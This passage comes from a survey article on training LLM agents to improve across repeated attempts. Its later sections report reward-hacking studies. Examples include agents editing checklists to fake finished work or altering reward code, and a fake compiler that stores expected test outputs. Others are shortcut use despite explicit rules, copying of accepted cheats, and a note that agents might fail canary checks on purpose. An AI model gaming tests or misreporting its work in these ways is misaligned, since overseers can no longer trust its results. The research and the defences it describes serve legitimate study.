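| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

PPO is the method most similar to HiPER. Writing out subgoals raised PPO's success rate by 13 points, and dividing the credit added another 14. HiPER led GiGPO by nearly 9 points, but about half of that lead disappeared when GiGPO used the same subgoal format.

HiPER has no memory of earlier attempts, so these results measure single attempts. It trains a planner to drop a bad subgoal during an attempt, but not to use a failed attempt to plan the next one.

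### Retrying from the step that failed

A reflection can also produce better training examples. In *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model reviews an attempt, explains what went wrong, and identifies the step where the trouble began. The environment goes back to that step, and the model continues with advice from this review in its prompt. The training example combines the original beginning with the new ending but omits the advice, so the model has to learn to act well without it.

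In the egg attempt, the model might identify the second search of the fridge as the mistake and suggest looking elsewhere. In the new version, the robot opens the fridge once and then goes to the countertop. This works well when the advice holds in any kitchen, such as not searching a place twice. But if the advice came from an attempt in which the robot had already found the egg on the countertop, removing the advice would train the robot to look on the countertop even in kitchens it has never seen.

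R³L makes three further changes to training:

- It excludes the shared beginning from the update, because both versions of the attempt contain the same actions there.
- It triples the weight of attempts that score above average, so that the many failures on hard tasks don't drown out the few successes.
- It trains the model to reproduce reflections and retries that led to a higher score.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, R³L raised the average reward on ALFWorld from GRPO's 0.720 to 0.928. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the rise was only from 0.933 to 0.948. The researchers then removed reflection from the smaller model's training:

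| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.720 | 0.614 | 0.366 |
| R³L without reflection and retries | 0.894 | 0.628 | 0.371 |
| Full R³L | 0.928 | 0.663 | 0.385 |

On ALFWorld, more than four fifths of the gain remained without reflection, so most of it came from the other changes, such as the extra weight on successes. Reflection accounted for most of the much smaller gains on WebShop and ScienceWorld.

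*Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PivoARL, which combines returning to a failed step with LaMer's sharing of credit across attempts. PivoARL keeps the advice in the prompt during the retry. If the retry succeeds, the actions before the failed step share the credit, but the failed step and everything after it do not. PivoARL also rewards the reflection.

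Suppose the robot opens the fridge, searches it repeatedly until time runs out, and then succeeds on a retry that starts from the second search. With a discount of 0.6 and a reward of 10, PivoARL gives 6 to the actions before the second search and 0 to the rest of the failed attempt. LaMer would give 6 to every action in the failed attempt, including the useless searches. But PivoARL's rule can deny credit to useful exploration that comes after a mistake. If the robot had wasted 40 steps at the fridge and then spotted the egg, the step that found the egg would get no credit from the retry.

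Guo and colleagues tested each part of PivoARL by removing it. The table gives success within three attempts for Qwen3-4B:

| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | MineSweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 89.8% | 89.8% | 48.4% |
| Full PivoARL | 94.5% | 100% | 78.1% |
| Without reflection | 87.5% | 86.3% | 50.5% |
| Restarting from the beginning | 86.7% | 98.4% | 61.5% |
| Without the special credit rule | 91.8% | 95.9% | 54.6% |

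On MineSweeper, going back to the failed step helped only with the credit rule, which stops training from rewarding the mistake. Without the rule, going back to that step was worse than restarting from the beginning.

The method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulator but not in a kitchen after an egg has broken. Retries are also easier if the planner can return to earlier states during testing, as it does in training. A MineSweeper player who resumes just before clicking on a mine keeps the squares already cleared, while a player using LaMer starts again.

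Comparisons between these papers are unreliable because LaMer's results vary so much. On WebShop, LaMer reached 89.1 percent in its own paper, 75.2 percent in Guo and colleagues' tests and 70.3 percent in Yang and colleagues' tests, which allowed at least as many attempts. On MineSweeper, PivoARL's 78.1 percent is above the 61.5 percent that Guo and colleagues measured for LaMer but below the 80.5 percent that LaMer reached in its own paper when its memory held only reflections.

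### New tasks and more attempts

A planner that has learned how to learn should also improve from attempt to attempt on tasks unlike those in its training. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They tested it on Mastermind, a code-breaking game, and on mazes it could see only one square at a time.

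The ORBIT method puts three attempts in one long prompt and rewards the model according to how many succeed. It does not discount rewards or instruct the model to reflect. The control was ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games, which rewarded each attempt separately.

| Success on the third attempt | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
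| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

ORBIT did better on both new games, and its success rate rose from one attempt to the next. Ordinary training produced much of the gain on mazes but left the model slightly worse at Mastermind, where each guess is useful mainly for what it reveals about the code.

After a failed first attempt at a maze, the ORBIT model visited an average of 4.7 new squares on its second attempt, compared with 1.6 for the untrained model. The model with ordinary training visited 4.1, so a model can learn to explore more after a failure without training across attempts. Larger models gained more, mainly on later attempts. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, matched GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025.

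Jiang and colleagues trained LaMer on four of ALFWorld's six task types and tested it on the other two. It succeeded on 81.0 percent of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1 percent after ordinary training, and on 50.2 percent of the tasks with two objects, compared with 36.0 percent. These tasks take place in the same simulated homes as the training tasks, so they are much more familiar to the model than Mastermind is to one trained on Blackjack.

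ORBIT used three attempts in both training and testing because longer histories would not fit in the model's prompt, so it provides no evidence about longer series. PivoARL was also trained with three attempts, but it was tested with up to eight. Its average success on MineSweeper and search questions rose from 47.0 percent on the first attempt to 74.7 percent within eight, while LaMer's rose from 41.4 to 62.4 percent. These figures count tasks solved at least once, so they cannot fall as attempts are added, but PivoARL's lead also grew, from about 6 points to 12.

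Most of these methods need a checker to tell the model that it has failed. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, introduced MR-Search, which trains agents to look up answers with a search engine and uses a checker only during training. A program compares each answer with the correct one. The update then compares each answer's result with those of answers at the same position in other series of attempts, and adds the results of later answers to the credit for earlier ones. In use, the agent gets no score, so it reflects and searches again without knowing whether its last answer was right. MR-Search improved accuracy over strong baselines by 9.2 to 19.3 percent in relative terms.

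### Better first attempts or better revision

A method can raise success within three attempts just by making the first attempt better. Comparing the lead on the first attempt with the lead within three helps to tell the two apart:

| Comparison | Task | Lead on the first attempt | Lead within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMer over GiGPO, Qwen3-4B | Sokoban | +0.8 | +11.8 |
| | MineSweeper | −7.9 | +19.3 |
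| | WebShop | −5.6 | +13.9 |
| LaMer over GiGPO, Llama 3.1 8B | Sokoban | +11.7 | +14.0 |
| | MineSweeper | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| PivoARL over LaMer, Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | +7.8 | +7.8 |
| | MineSweeper | +8.6 | +16.6 |

With Qwen3-4B, all of LaMer's advantage appeared after the first attempt. With Llama on Sokoban, most of the advantage was already there on the first attempt, and on ALFWorld, PivoARL's lead over LaMer didn't grow with later attempts. Guo and colleagues suggest that retries from the failed step improve first attempts because training then has many pairs of attempts that share a state but end differently. R³L is designed to improve first attempts, since it removes the advice before training.

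LaMer's lead could grow with each attempt even if the model isn't using its failures. Jiang and colleagues found that its attempts vary more than GiGPO's, and more varied attempts would solve more tasks within three tries even without any memory. They tested GiGPO with a memory but not LaMer without one. The second test would show whether the lead comes from using past failures or from more varied attempts.

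Whether a weaker first attempt is acceptable depends on the task. On MineSweeper, LaMer succeeds on its first attempt 44 percent of the time and GiGPO 52 percent, so GiGPO is the better choice when only one attempt is allowed. WebShop simulates a shop, so an agent can buy the wrong item and start afresh without losing money, but exploring this way in a real shop would spend the user's money.

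## What happens when the reward is wrong

Retrying, revision and training are all meant to raise the score, so all of them can go wrong when the score doesn't match what the designer wants. This can happen even in a loop with fixed weights, because making attempts, scoring them and building on the best ones is already a form of optimisation. If the score has a flaw, the loop is more likely to keep attempts that exploit it. Researchers call this *in-context reward hacking*.

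Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes three things that optimisation can change: the model's weights, the choice among its outputs, and the text in its prompt. A revision loop changes the last two. Wahi argues that nobody can rank the three by risk just from how far each one moves a system from its original behaviour, because the risk also depends on where the flaw in the score lies. If only a very unusual plan could exploit the flaw, a program that picks the best of six ordinary attempts will probably never encounter one, but advice in the prompt may lead the planner to it.

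### A faulty checker and six attempts

The simplest case involves no learning. Suppose the egg robot retries without memory and succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts. The checker passes every success but also passes 10 percent of failures, for example when a cold egg looks hot in the last image. The loop stops at the first pass or after six attempts.

- An attempt passes with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.
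- The loop reports success on 1 − 0.72⁶ = 86 percent of tasks.
- Only 0.2 / 0.28 = 71 percent of the passes are real, so the robot actually serves a hot egg in 61 percent of tasks.
- With a perfect checker, it would serve one in 1 − 0.8⁶ = 74 percent.

The errors therefore do more than inflate the report. They also lower real success from 74 to 61 percent, because a false pass ends the loop before a later attempt can succeed. The gap between reported and real success grows with the number of attempts:

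| Attempts allowed | Reported success | Real success | Real success with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 63% | 45% | 49% |
| 6 | 86% | 61% | 74% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 71% | 99% |

With this checker, no number of attempts can bring real success above 71 percent.

Revision can make results worse if the planner learns what the checker accepts. Suppose that after the first attempt, the share of failed attempts that the checker passes rises from 10 to 30 percent, while the real chance of success stays at 20 percent. The loop then reports a 96 percent success rate when the true rate is 51 percent. Anyone who looked only at the reported rate would conclude that revision had helped.

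### Four routes to a higher score

A loop can raise its score without doing the task better in at least four ways:

| Route | Example in the egg task | Evidence with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Honest revision towards a faulty score | The checker wrongly reports that the egg belongs in the sink, and the planner changes the plan to match | Observed in programming |
| Choosing subgoals that are easy to complete | "Heat the egg" becomes "put the egg in the microwave" | Mostly argued for, with related behaviour in programming |
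| Pleasing a judge | The robot's report describes the egg so well that the judge passes it cold | Observed in essay writing |
| Interfering with the checker | The robot alters a record that the checker relies on | Observed in artificial tasks that honest work couldn't pass |

Of the ways to exploit a wrong reward, choosing easy subgoals is the most specific to planners. A planner that gets a progress reward for completing its own subgoals can earn it by setting easy ones. An outcome reward computed by a program doesn't have this weakness, because the planner can't change the goal of the task.

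*Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that rewards an agent for each completed subgoal. Its designers limited the reward because they noticed that an agent could complete the same subgoal several times within a plan. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a search tool because the procedure requires it, then guess the answer without using the results. Agents that do this would pass a check for the subgoal "search for the answer".

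Neither case involves a planner with fixed weights that makes its subgoals easier in order to raise its score. Such behaviour would be hard to recognise, because making subgoals easier is often the right thing to do. Aghzal and colleagues found that, on live websites, splitting a subgoal often turned it from impossible to achievable. The share of completed subgoals rises whether the planner divides the task into manageable steps or drops the hard part.

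### Early experiments

In 2024, Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite tweets to make them more engaging. The tweets also became more toxic, according to a summary in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024). The score didn't include toxicity, so this was a harmful side effect of pursuing an incomplete goal. Pan, He and colleagues wanted to know whether the score could also diverge from the quality it was supposed to measure.

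The experiment started with 23 college application essays by human writers. One model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, served as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10 using a written rubric, and the author rewrote it. Three human readers with a background in the humanities scored each version using the same rubric, and no reader saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

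With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose while the human ratings levelled off and then fell in the last round. GPT-4 also scored its essays too generously, but the human ratings of its later versions rose.

The judge's inflated scores seem to depend on what the author and judge have in their prompts. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was large when both roles were given the same number of earlier versions, but it wasn't statistically significant when one was given more than the other. Pan, He and colleagues suggest that the two roles share the same blind spots because they are the same model. One of their results makes this less likely, because the model's scores stayed close to the human ones when it scored each essay separately, without the earlier conversation. An essay that exploited a fixed blind spot should have received an inflated score there too.

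In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) studied whether models interfere with the checker. They used a loop much like Reflexion, but also included the earlier rewards in the prompt for each new attempt. In one task, the model could earn a high reward only by altering a checklist to make it look as if it had finished work it had not done. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, but did it in 2 percent of its series of attempts with reflection. Other models rarely did it in a single attempt, but reached rates of up to 97 percent with reflection.

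The 10,000 separate attempts make luck an unlikely explanation, so the reflections and rewards must have led the model to the trick. But honest work could never earn the reward, and the loop kept prompting the model to improve until it cheated, so the experiment doesn't show how often reflection would lead to cheating on a task the model could do honestly.

Reflection alone never led a model to change the code that calculates its reward. McKee-Reid and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on successful examples of gaming other tasks, and in two of three training runs the model did change this code, though very rarely.

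### Wrong feedback on correct programs

Honest revision towards a faulty score is the easiest route to test, because researchers can put a known error into the feedback. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of training models to revise their programs, did this with 184 programming problems. For each problem, the researchers swapped the expected answers of two tests used for feedback, making both wrong. After each program, the model saw one test that it had failed. Hidden tests, all correct, measured real success.

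A correct program fails both swapped tests, so the loop always asks for another revision and gives wrong feedback as the reason. The table gives the share of programs that were really correct:

| Model | First program | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
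| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 25.0% |

All four models ended worse than they started. GPT-5 changed programs to fit a wrong test in one round, then often undid the change when a correct test failed in the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost correct programs almost steadily, although it improved from round to round on problems with correct tests.

In one example, the model had to write a program that recognises prime numbers. The wrong tests led it to accept 0 as prime and reject 2, with comments saying that the feedback required this. It added an explicit exception for 0, but most models did this fairly rarely. More often, the model concluded that it had misunderstood the problem and wrote a program for a different one. Chen and colleagues call this *semantic drifting*, and it made up 40 to 70 percent of the errors for most models. It is harder to spot than an exception for a single input, because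 the program still looks like a sensible solution to some problem.

A loop that revises plans could drift in the same way. If a judge keeps rejecting a hot egg because no steam is visible, the planner may infer that the person wanted boiled water.

Chen and colleagues also counted how often a revision made a program pass a wrong test while still passing all the correct feedback tests. Training on several rounds of revision raised the count from 61 to 196 for one small model and from 229 to 855 for the other. They conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies reward hacking. Part of the increase probably reflects ability, because the trained models are better at passing the correct tests. The trained models' accuracy didn't fall much faster over eight revisions. The trained version of Qwen3-8B lost 11.8 percent of its initial accuracy, compared with 10.3 percent for the original. The trained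 version of R1-Distill lost 12.5 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for the original.

In preliminary training runs for the same work, Chen and colleagues rewarded each program in proportion to the tests it passed. The models learned to keep writing partly correct programs, so the researchers switched to a reward with a few fixed levels and a large bonus for passing every test. Progress rewards for subgoals also give partial credit and could have the same effect in training.

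### Passing the tests that an agent can see

In COBALT, the feedback was false. A score can also mislead when every test is correct but the tests cover too little. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had coding agents build 30 large programs, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of single features as often as they liked. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real users would. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, and a hidden test might join them, group the rows and filter the groups in one query. The researchers define the *reward hacking gap* as

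Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points between visible and hidden scores with each of three search methods. Larger programs had larger gaps. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

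| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| "Compiler" that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% |
| Database with a separate component for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| Compiler that a model built under human supervision, using other tests | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The first two rows show how selecting by score can discard honest work. One agent wrote a real compiler, then produced a program that stored the expected output for each visible test. The search program kept the stored answers because they scored higher.

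Such deliberate exploits were rare. The database in the third row is more typical and is the closest observed parallel to choosing easy subgoals. Its components each complete their own part of the task but don't share the information they need to work together. The egg robot would do something similar if it completed "heat an egg" with one egg and "put an egg on the table" with another.

The gap measures how far the visible score overstates quality, but not all of it comes from optimising that score. The supervised compiler in the last row had a gap of 14.5 points, although nobody had developed it against SpecBench's visible tests. It compiled valid programs well but accepted invalid ones, which its developers' tests had never included. Hidden tests that combine features are also harder than visible ones, so a weak program will have a gap even if it doesn't exploit the visible tests.

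Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap between the scores agents could see and their results on the real test, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. An earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues tracked this gap over 100 rounds of revision. Agents based on three models from late 2025 tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips) and improve solutions to 10 optimisation problems. The agents could see how fast a kernel ran by itself, but the real test was whether it sped up the training of a complete model. For the optimisation problems, they could see their scores on a few test cases, but the real test used the full set.

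The visible score improved without any real improvement in 73.8 percent of the kernel runs and 46.8 percent of the others. On the kernels, the gap between visible and real success grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The researchers use a broad definition of reward hacking that includes all these cases. A kernel can really be faster and still make no difference to overall speed, for example because it accounts for little of the running time.

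### Shortcuts that an agent could ignore

Agents in some of these experiments had no honest way to score well. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents a choice between honest and dishonest approaches in two of its three tasks. Each task was to predict a value from a table of data. The agent could repeatedly revise its program and see its score on a visible test set, while a hidden test set measured whether the predictions worked on new data.

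- **Shared sources.** Several rows come from the same source, such as one device, and each source shifts the value by its own amount. An agent can look up this shift in the training data instead of predicting from the measurements, but the hidden set contains only new sources.
- **Near-copies.** Each visible test row has near-copies in the training data with the same value. The hidden set has none.
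- **Nothing to learn.** The correct answers are coin flips, so an honest agent can do no better than 50 percent.

Two judge models classified 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5 percent with shared sources, 72.5 percent with near-copies and 16.3 percent with coin flips. Of the seven agents, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1 percent. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8 percent, partly because it often logged no experiments.

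Looking up a source is sometimes legitimate. For example, a company that wants predictions for devices it already owns should use what it knows about each one. In half of the runs, the instructions didn't mention new data, and the agents may have treated the shortcut as legitimate. The other half had a rule against such shortcuts, but the rate of shortcut use fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2 to 37.8 percent.

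For six of the seven agents, a judge model found signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut in at least 88 percent of its hacked runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly questioned whether the shortcut was valid in about a third of its hacked runs but still submitted the result.

BAITBENCH measures how willing agents are to take a shortcut. It doesn't compare many rounds of revision with a single try, so it provides no evidence that revision makes agents more willing.

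### How one cheat leads to another

Once a planner has found a hack, the loop's memory can preserve it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory that carried over between games. The environment let them cheat by finding the hidden word. Three models often played several games before they first cheated, but after that they almost always cheated. Two other models never cheated in this setting.

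Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, varied what was in the record. The study, from November 2026, consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the fault. The figures below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments:

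| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Honest teammates' work only | 4% |
| Six honest teammates failing the faulty test | 14% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, first accepted and then reversed by an audit | 68% |
| Its own earlier cheat, marked as accepted | 86% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

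The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The verdict clearly made a difference, since a single line about an audit cut cheating from 96 to 68 percent within one experiment. But agents shown a rejected cheat still cheated far more than agents shown no cheat. This matters for revision loops, which deliberately put rejected attempts into the prompt. Such loops also commonly produce records of honest failures. A record of this kind raised cheating to 14 percent, while only 2 of 314 agents with an empty record cheated in the same experiment.

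Telling agents how the system scores them was enough to produce a first cheat. Of 68 lone agents who were told that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents who had an empty record and were not told this, 4 cheated.

Agents carried the habit over to new problems mainly when they had the full record. When agents moved to a second problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only written notes from the first one, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Kwon and colleagues similarly found that models copied ordinary failed programs from the full text but rarely from a reflection.

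Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, all of it unlabelled. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11 percent of agents in the first round to 30 percent three rounds later. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread didn't always last.

Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The study covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A planner whose honest attempts sometimes pass would have less reason to copy a cheat.

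### An agent that came to hack less

Repeated optimisation doesn't always increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes AIDE², a system that improves the code around a language model while the model's weights stay fixed. This code determines which solutions the agent builds on, what it remembers and what goes into its prompts. Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

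The researchers, some of whom led the work on SpecBench, then tested for reward hacking on GPU kernels, a kind of task not used in choosing the rewrites. For 38 pairs of a kernel and a model, they checked whether the kernel's speedup persisted when it was used to train the model.

| Agent | Pairs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 55% |
| After step 47 | 39% |
| After step 85 | 32% |
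| Agent that human engineers had developed | 39% |

With 38 pairs, the fall from 55 to 32 percent means about nine fewer cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The way AIDE² chose its rewrites may explain the difference from the earlier study. The agent saw only the visible score while it worked on a task, but AIDE² compared the rewritten agents by their scores on hidden data, so a rewrite that merely made the agent better at gaming visible scores would gain nothing. The final agent also has a standing instruction to prefer solutions that will work on data it can't see. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites reduced the hacking.

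The final agent also contained a patch to the evaluation. The scoring script for one task had been failing every test case whenever a single case crashed, and the patch stopped this. Srikanth and colleagues describe the change as a repair, which seems right. But it presumably raised the agent's score, and a loop that selects by score would also favour a change that made the evaluation too lenient.

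### Hacking a score that the planner barely uses

Kwon and colleagues found that small and mid-sized models copy the attempts in their prompt almost regardless of how those attempts scored. Reward hacking can still occur when a planner hardly uses its scores, because much of the optimisation takes place outside the model. In the calculation with six attempts, the planner is never given a score, and the stopping rule alone produces the false successes. In SpecBench, the search program selected the stored answers over the real compiler.

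Prompts can also contain feedback other than scores. The models in COBALT received the answer that a test expected, which gave them something specific to change. Vaid's agents read that a cheat had been accepted, and they often cited this as a reason to copy it. These labels may have had more effect than the scores in Kwon and colleagues' study because a verdict in words can sound like permission in a way that a number doesn't. This explanation is a guess, since the models and tasks also differed.

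A model can copy a hack from an earlier attempt without understanding the score, but only if the hack is in its prompt. If the loop stops at the first pass, a flawed plan that passes the check ends the task, so it never appears in the prompt for a later attempt at that task. It can still affect other tasks if the system stores successful attempts or draws lessons from them. Agents that continue after a pass to look for a higher score, as the SpecBench agents did, can keep building on the flawed plan.

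For planners that revise subgoals, the best-supported risk is the effect of the stopping rule, because it follows from arithmetic and judges do pass some failures. A planner would probably also follow wrong feedback, since even GPT-5 did so on programs, where it could have checked the feedback against the problem statement. The idea that a planner with fixed weights would gradually choose easier subgoals is still a conjecture. Testing it would require a planner that revises its own subgoals over many rounds, with a progress reward in its prompt and a separate, hidden check on the whole task. If the planner's subgoal score rose while the hidden result stayed the same, repeating the experiment with random scores would test whether the planner was responding to the reward or just copying its earlier plans.

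## Checks that limit reward hacking

A hidden check on the whole task helps only if it measures the real result. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested how much this matters in a small pilot from July 2026. An agent repeatedly edited a simulated website to get more visitors to sign up. After each edit, an evaluator either kept the change or restored the previous version.

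The agent was the same throughout, but there were three kinds of evaluator:

- **Self-approval.** The loop kept every edit that the agent described as an improvement.
- **A judge.** A stronger model read the agent's summary, the full files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to demand evidence and to reject by default.
- **Real results.** A program kept an edit only if the number of simulated sign-ups rose.

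The simulator calculated sign-ups from four properties of the site, such as the size of the page and the number of steps in the form. It ran on a network the agent could not reach. Each evaluator controlled three runs of six edits, for a total of 54 edits. The agent claimed an improvement for every edit, but 56 percent of them left sign-ups unchanged or reduced them.

| Evaluator | Unhelpful edits accepted | Helpful edits accepted | Sign-ups at the peak | Sign-ups at the end |
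|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-approval | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Real results | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Sign-ups are averages over three runs and started at 33.3. The rule guarantees the perfect decisions in the last row, so only the other two rows are informative. The judge approved a new banner with a list of benefits, which made the page larger and reduced sign-ups by 23. It rejected two rewrites that would have increased sign-ups by 15 and 16. It had information about the page's size, but not about how much size mattered to visitors.

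The judge also rejected an edit that removed email verification, because this would attract unverified sign-ups, but the simulator counted the edit as a gain of 7. A real company might agree with the judge, so even the simulator's "real result" was a proxy for what the company would want.

In a control task, the site had to meet five visible requirements, such as an email field and text of 40 to 80 words. The judge made no mistakes, because everything it needed was in the files. Self-approval still failed, and half the edits it accepted achieved nothing.

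Park and Choi also tested a variant in which the agent was told only whether the program had accepted or rejected its edit. This variant ended with 110.0 sign-ups on average, compared with 113.0 when the agent also saw the numbers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the right edits, and hiding the score from the planner may reduce performance only slightly.

The pilot used one agent model and one main task, and the researchers decided how strongly each property affected sign-ups. They also changed their main measure. They had originally planned to count only accepted edits with exactly zero effect as errors. By that definition, none of the three evaluators made any errors, because every bad edit they accepted did damage. Counting damage is more sensible, but the change is another reason to treat the results as exploratory.

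### Judges inside a loop

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes similar problems in loops that ran for several months on contract review and code assessment. In these loops, one model rewrote the prompt of another, and the system kept the version with the better score. The paper, from September 2026, lists eleven ways in which the scores failed. Four of them show how different the causes can be:

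| What happened | Measured result | Real result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents found stored answers and copied them | 100% of cases passed | 68.1% passed when the files were out of reach |
| The optimiser filled explanations with terms that the judge favoured | Passing explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | The agent found faults no more accurately |
| The optimiser replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder | Average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points | The judge no longer produced any ratings |
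| A data error marked faulty contracts as acceptable | Changes that agreed with the wrong labels scored better | The optimiser deleted correct tax rules |

In the placeholder case, a program filled in 3 out of 5 wherever a rating was missing. These 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores were, so the loop selected the broken prompt.

Wahi first tried to improve the judge. Four rounds of revising its instructions never raised its exact agreement with the reference scores above the initial 46.3 percent. Making the judge write its explanation before its score raised agreement to 51.9 percent, but that gain is only three of 54 codebases in a single run, and a model had produced most of the reference scores. Wahi's main recommendation, which doesn't depend on this result, is to treat the judge's scores as advice and let fixed checks overrule them.

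This field report covers one model family, and outsiders cannot reproduce it because the systems are private. Its loops revised prompts rather than lists of subgoals, so the checks below are adapted for planners.

### A score the planner never sees

A held-out score comes from tasks or tests that never appear in the planner's prompt. It reveals plans that work only on the visible tests, such as the stored compiler answers in SpecBench. Choosing rewrites by their held-out scores may also explain why the agent in AIDE² came to hack less.

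Wahi split each larger set of cases before the loop started and kept the split fixed. In the largest set, 81 cases guided the changes and 19 stayed hidden. After one round of optimisation, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the hidden ones. Wahi considers the close match unlikely to be a coincidence, but the gain on the hidden cases amounts to only two more passes out of 19.

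Small hidden sets give imprecise estimates of a planner's success rate. If the true rate is 50 percent, the standard error of the measured rate is about 18 percentage points with eight tasks and 5 with 100. Most of Wahi's other hidden sets had only four to eight cases, enough to reveal a large drop in performance but not a modest one.

The hidden score should come from a different kind of check than the visible score. Hiding the tasks doesn't help if the same faulty judge scores both sets, because an agent that uses terms the judge scores highly will also do well on contracts it has never seen. For the egg robot, the visible score could be a judge's opinion of the final image, and the hidden score could be a thermometer reading, though neither check would detect that the robot had broken a plate on the way.

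A hidden score also becomes less independent each time the loop uses it to accept or reject a plan, because the decision gives the planner a little information about what passes. After many rounds, the designer needs another set of tasks that has not been used to select plans.

Wahi adds *canary cases*, which no honest agent can pass. The idea came from an authoring mistake in which the answer marked as correct reported a harmless full stop as a serious violation. Agents that copied stored answers passed this case, which exposed them. A canary for the egg robot would be a kitchen without an egg. If the loop reports a hot egg there, either the checker is broken or the robot has found a way around it. An agent could avoid detection by failing the canary on purpose, though Wahi hasn't seen this happen.

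### Fixed programs for exact conditions

A program should decide anything that it can test exactly, such as the egg's location and temperature, and whether every object in the plan exists. Persuasive wording doesn't affect such a test. In Wahi's system, programs check each proposed change before the judge does. If a program rejects the change, the judge can't approve it.

Over about 50 rounds, the automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Three would have told the agent to read files or run commands, and two contained too many examples. Six others passed the first automatic checks and the judge's review, but rerunning the tests showed that they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. A plausible revision of a plan can fail in the same way, so the loop should keep the last version that worked.

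Running the tests uses most of the tokens. In the one run with a full token count, testing took about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing failures, writing changes and judging them took about 15,000. Checks on the text that use few tokens are worth running first because they can make a full test unnecessary.

Fixed programs miss problems that nobody thought to test for. One of Wahi's programs searches for known ways of telling an agent to open files, so it would miss a new wording. Programs can also contain mistakes. The program that filled in missing ratings should have reported a failure instead. Another rejected correct quotations that shared less than half of their words with the reference passage, often because the agent had left out a standard introduction.

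### Subgoals that need a second opinion

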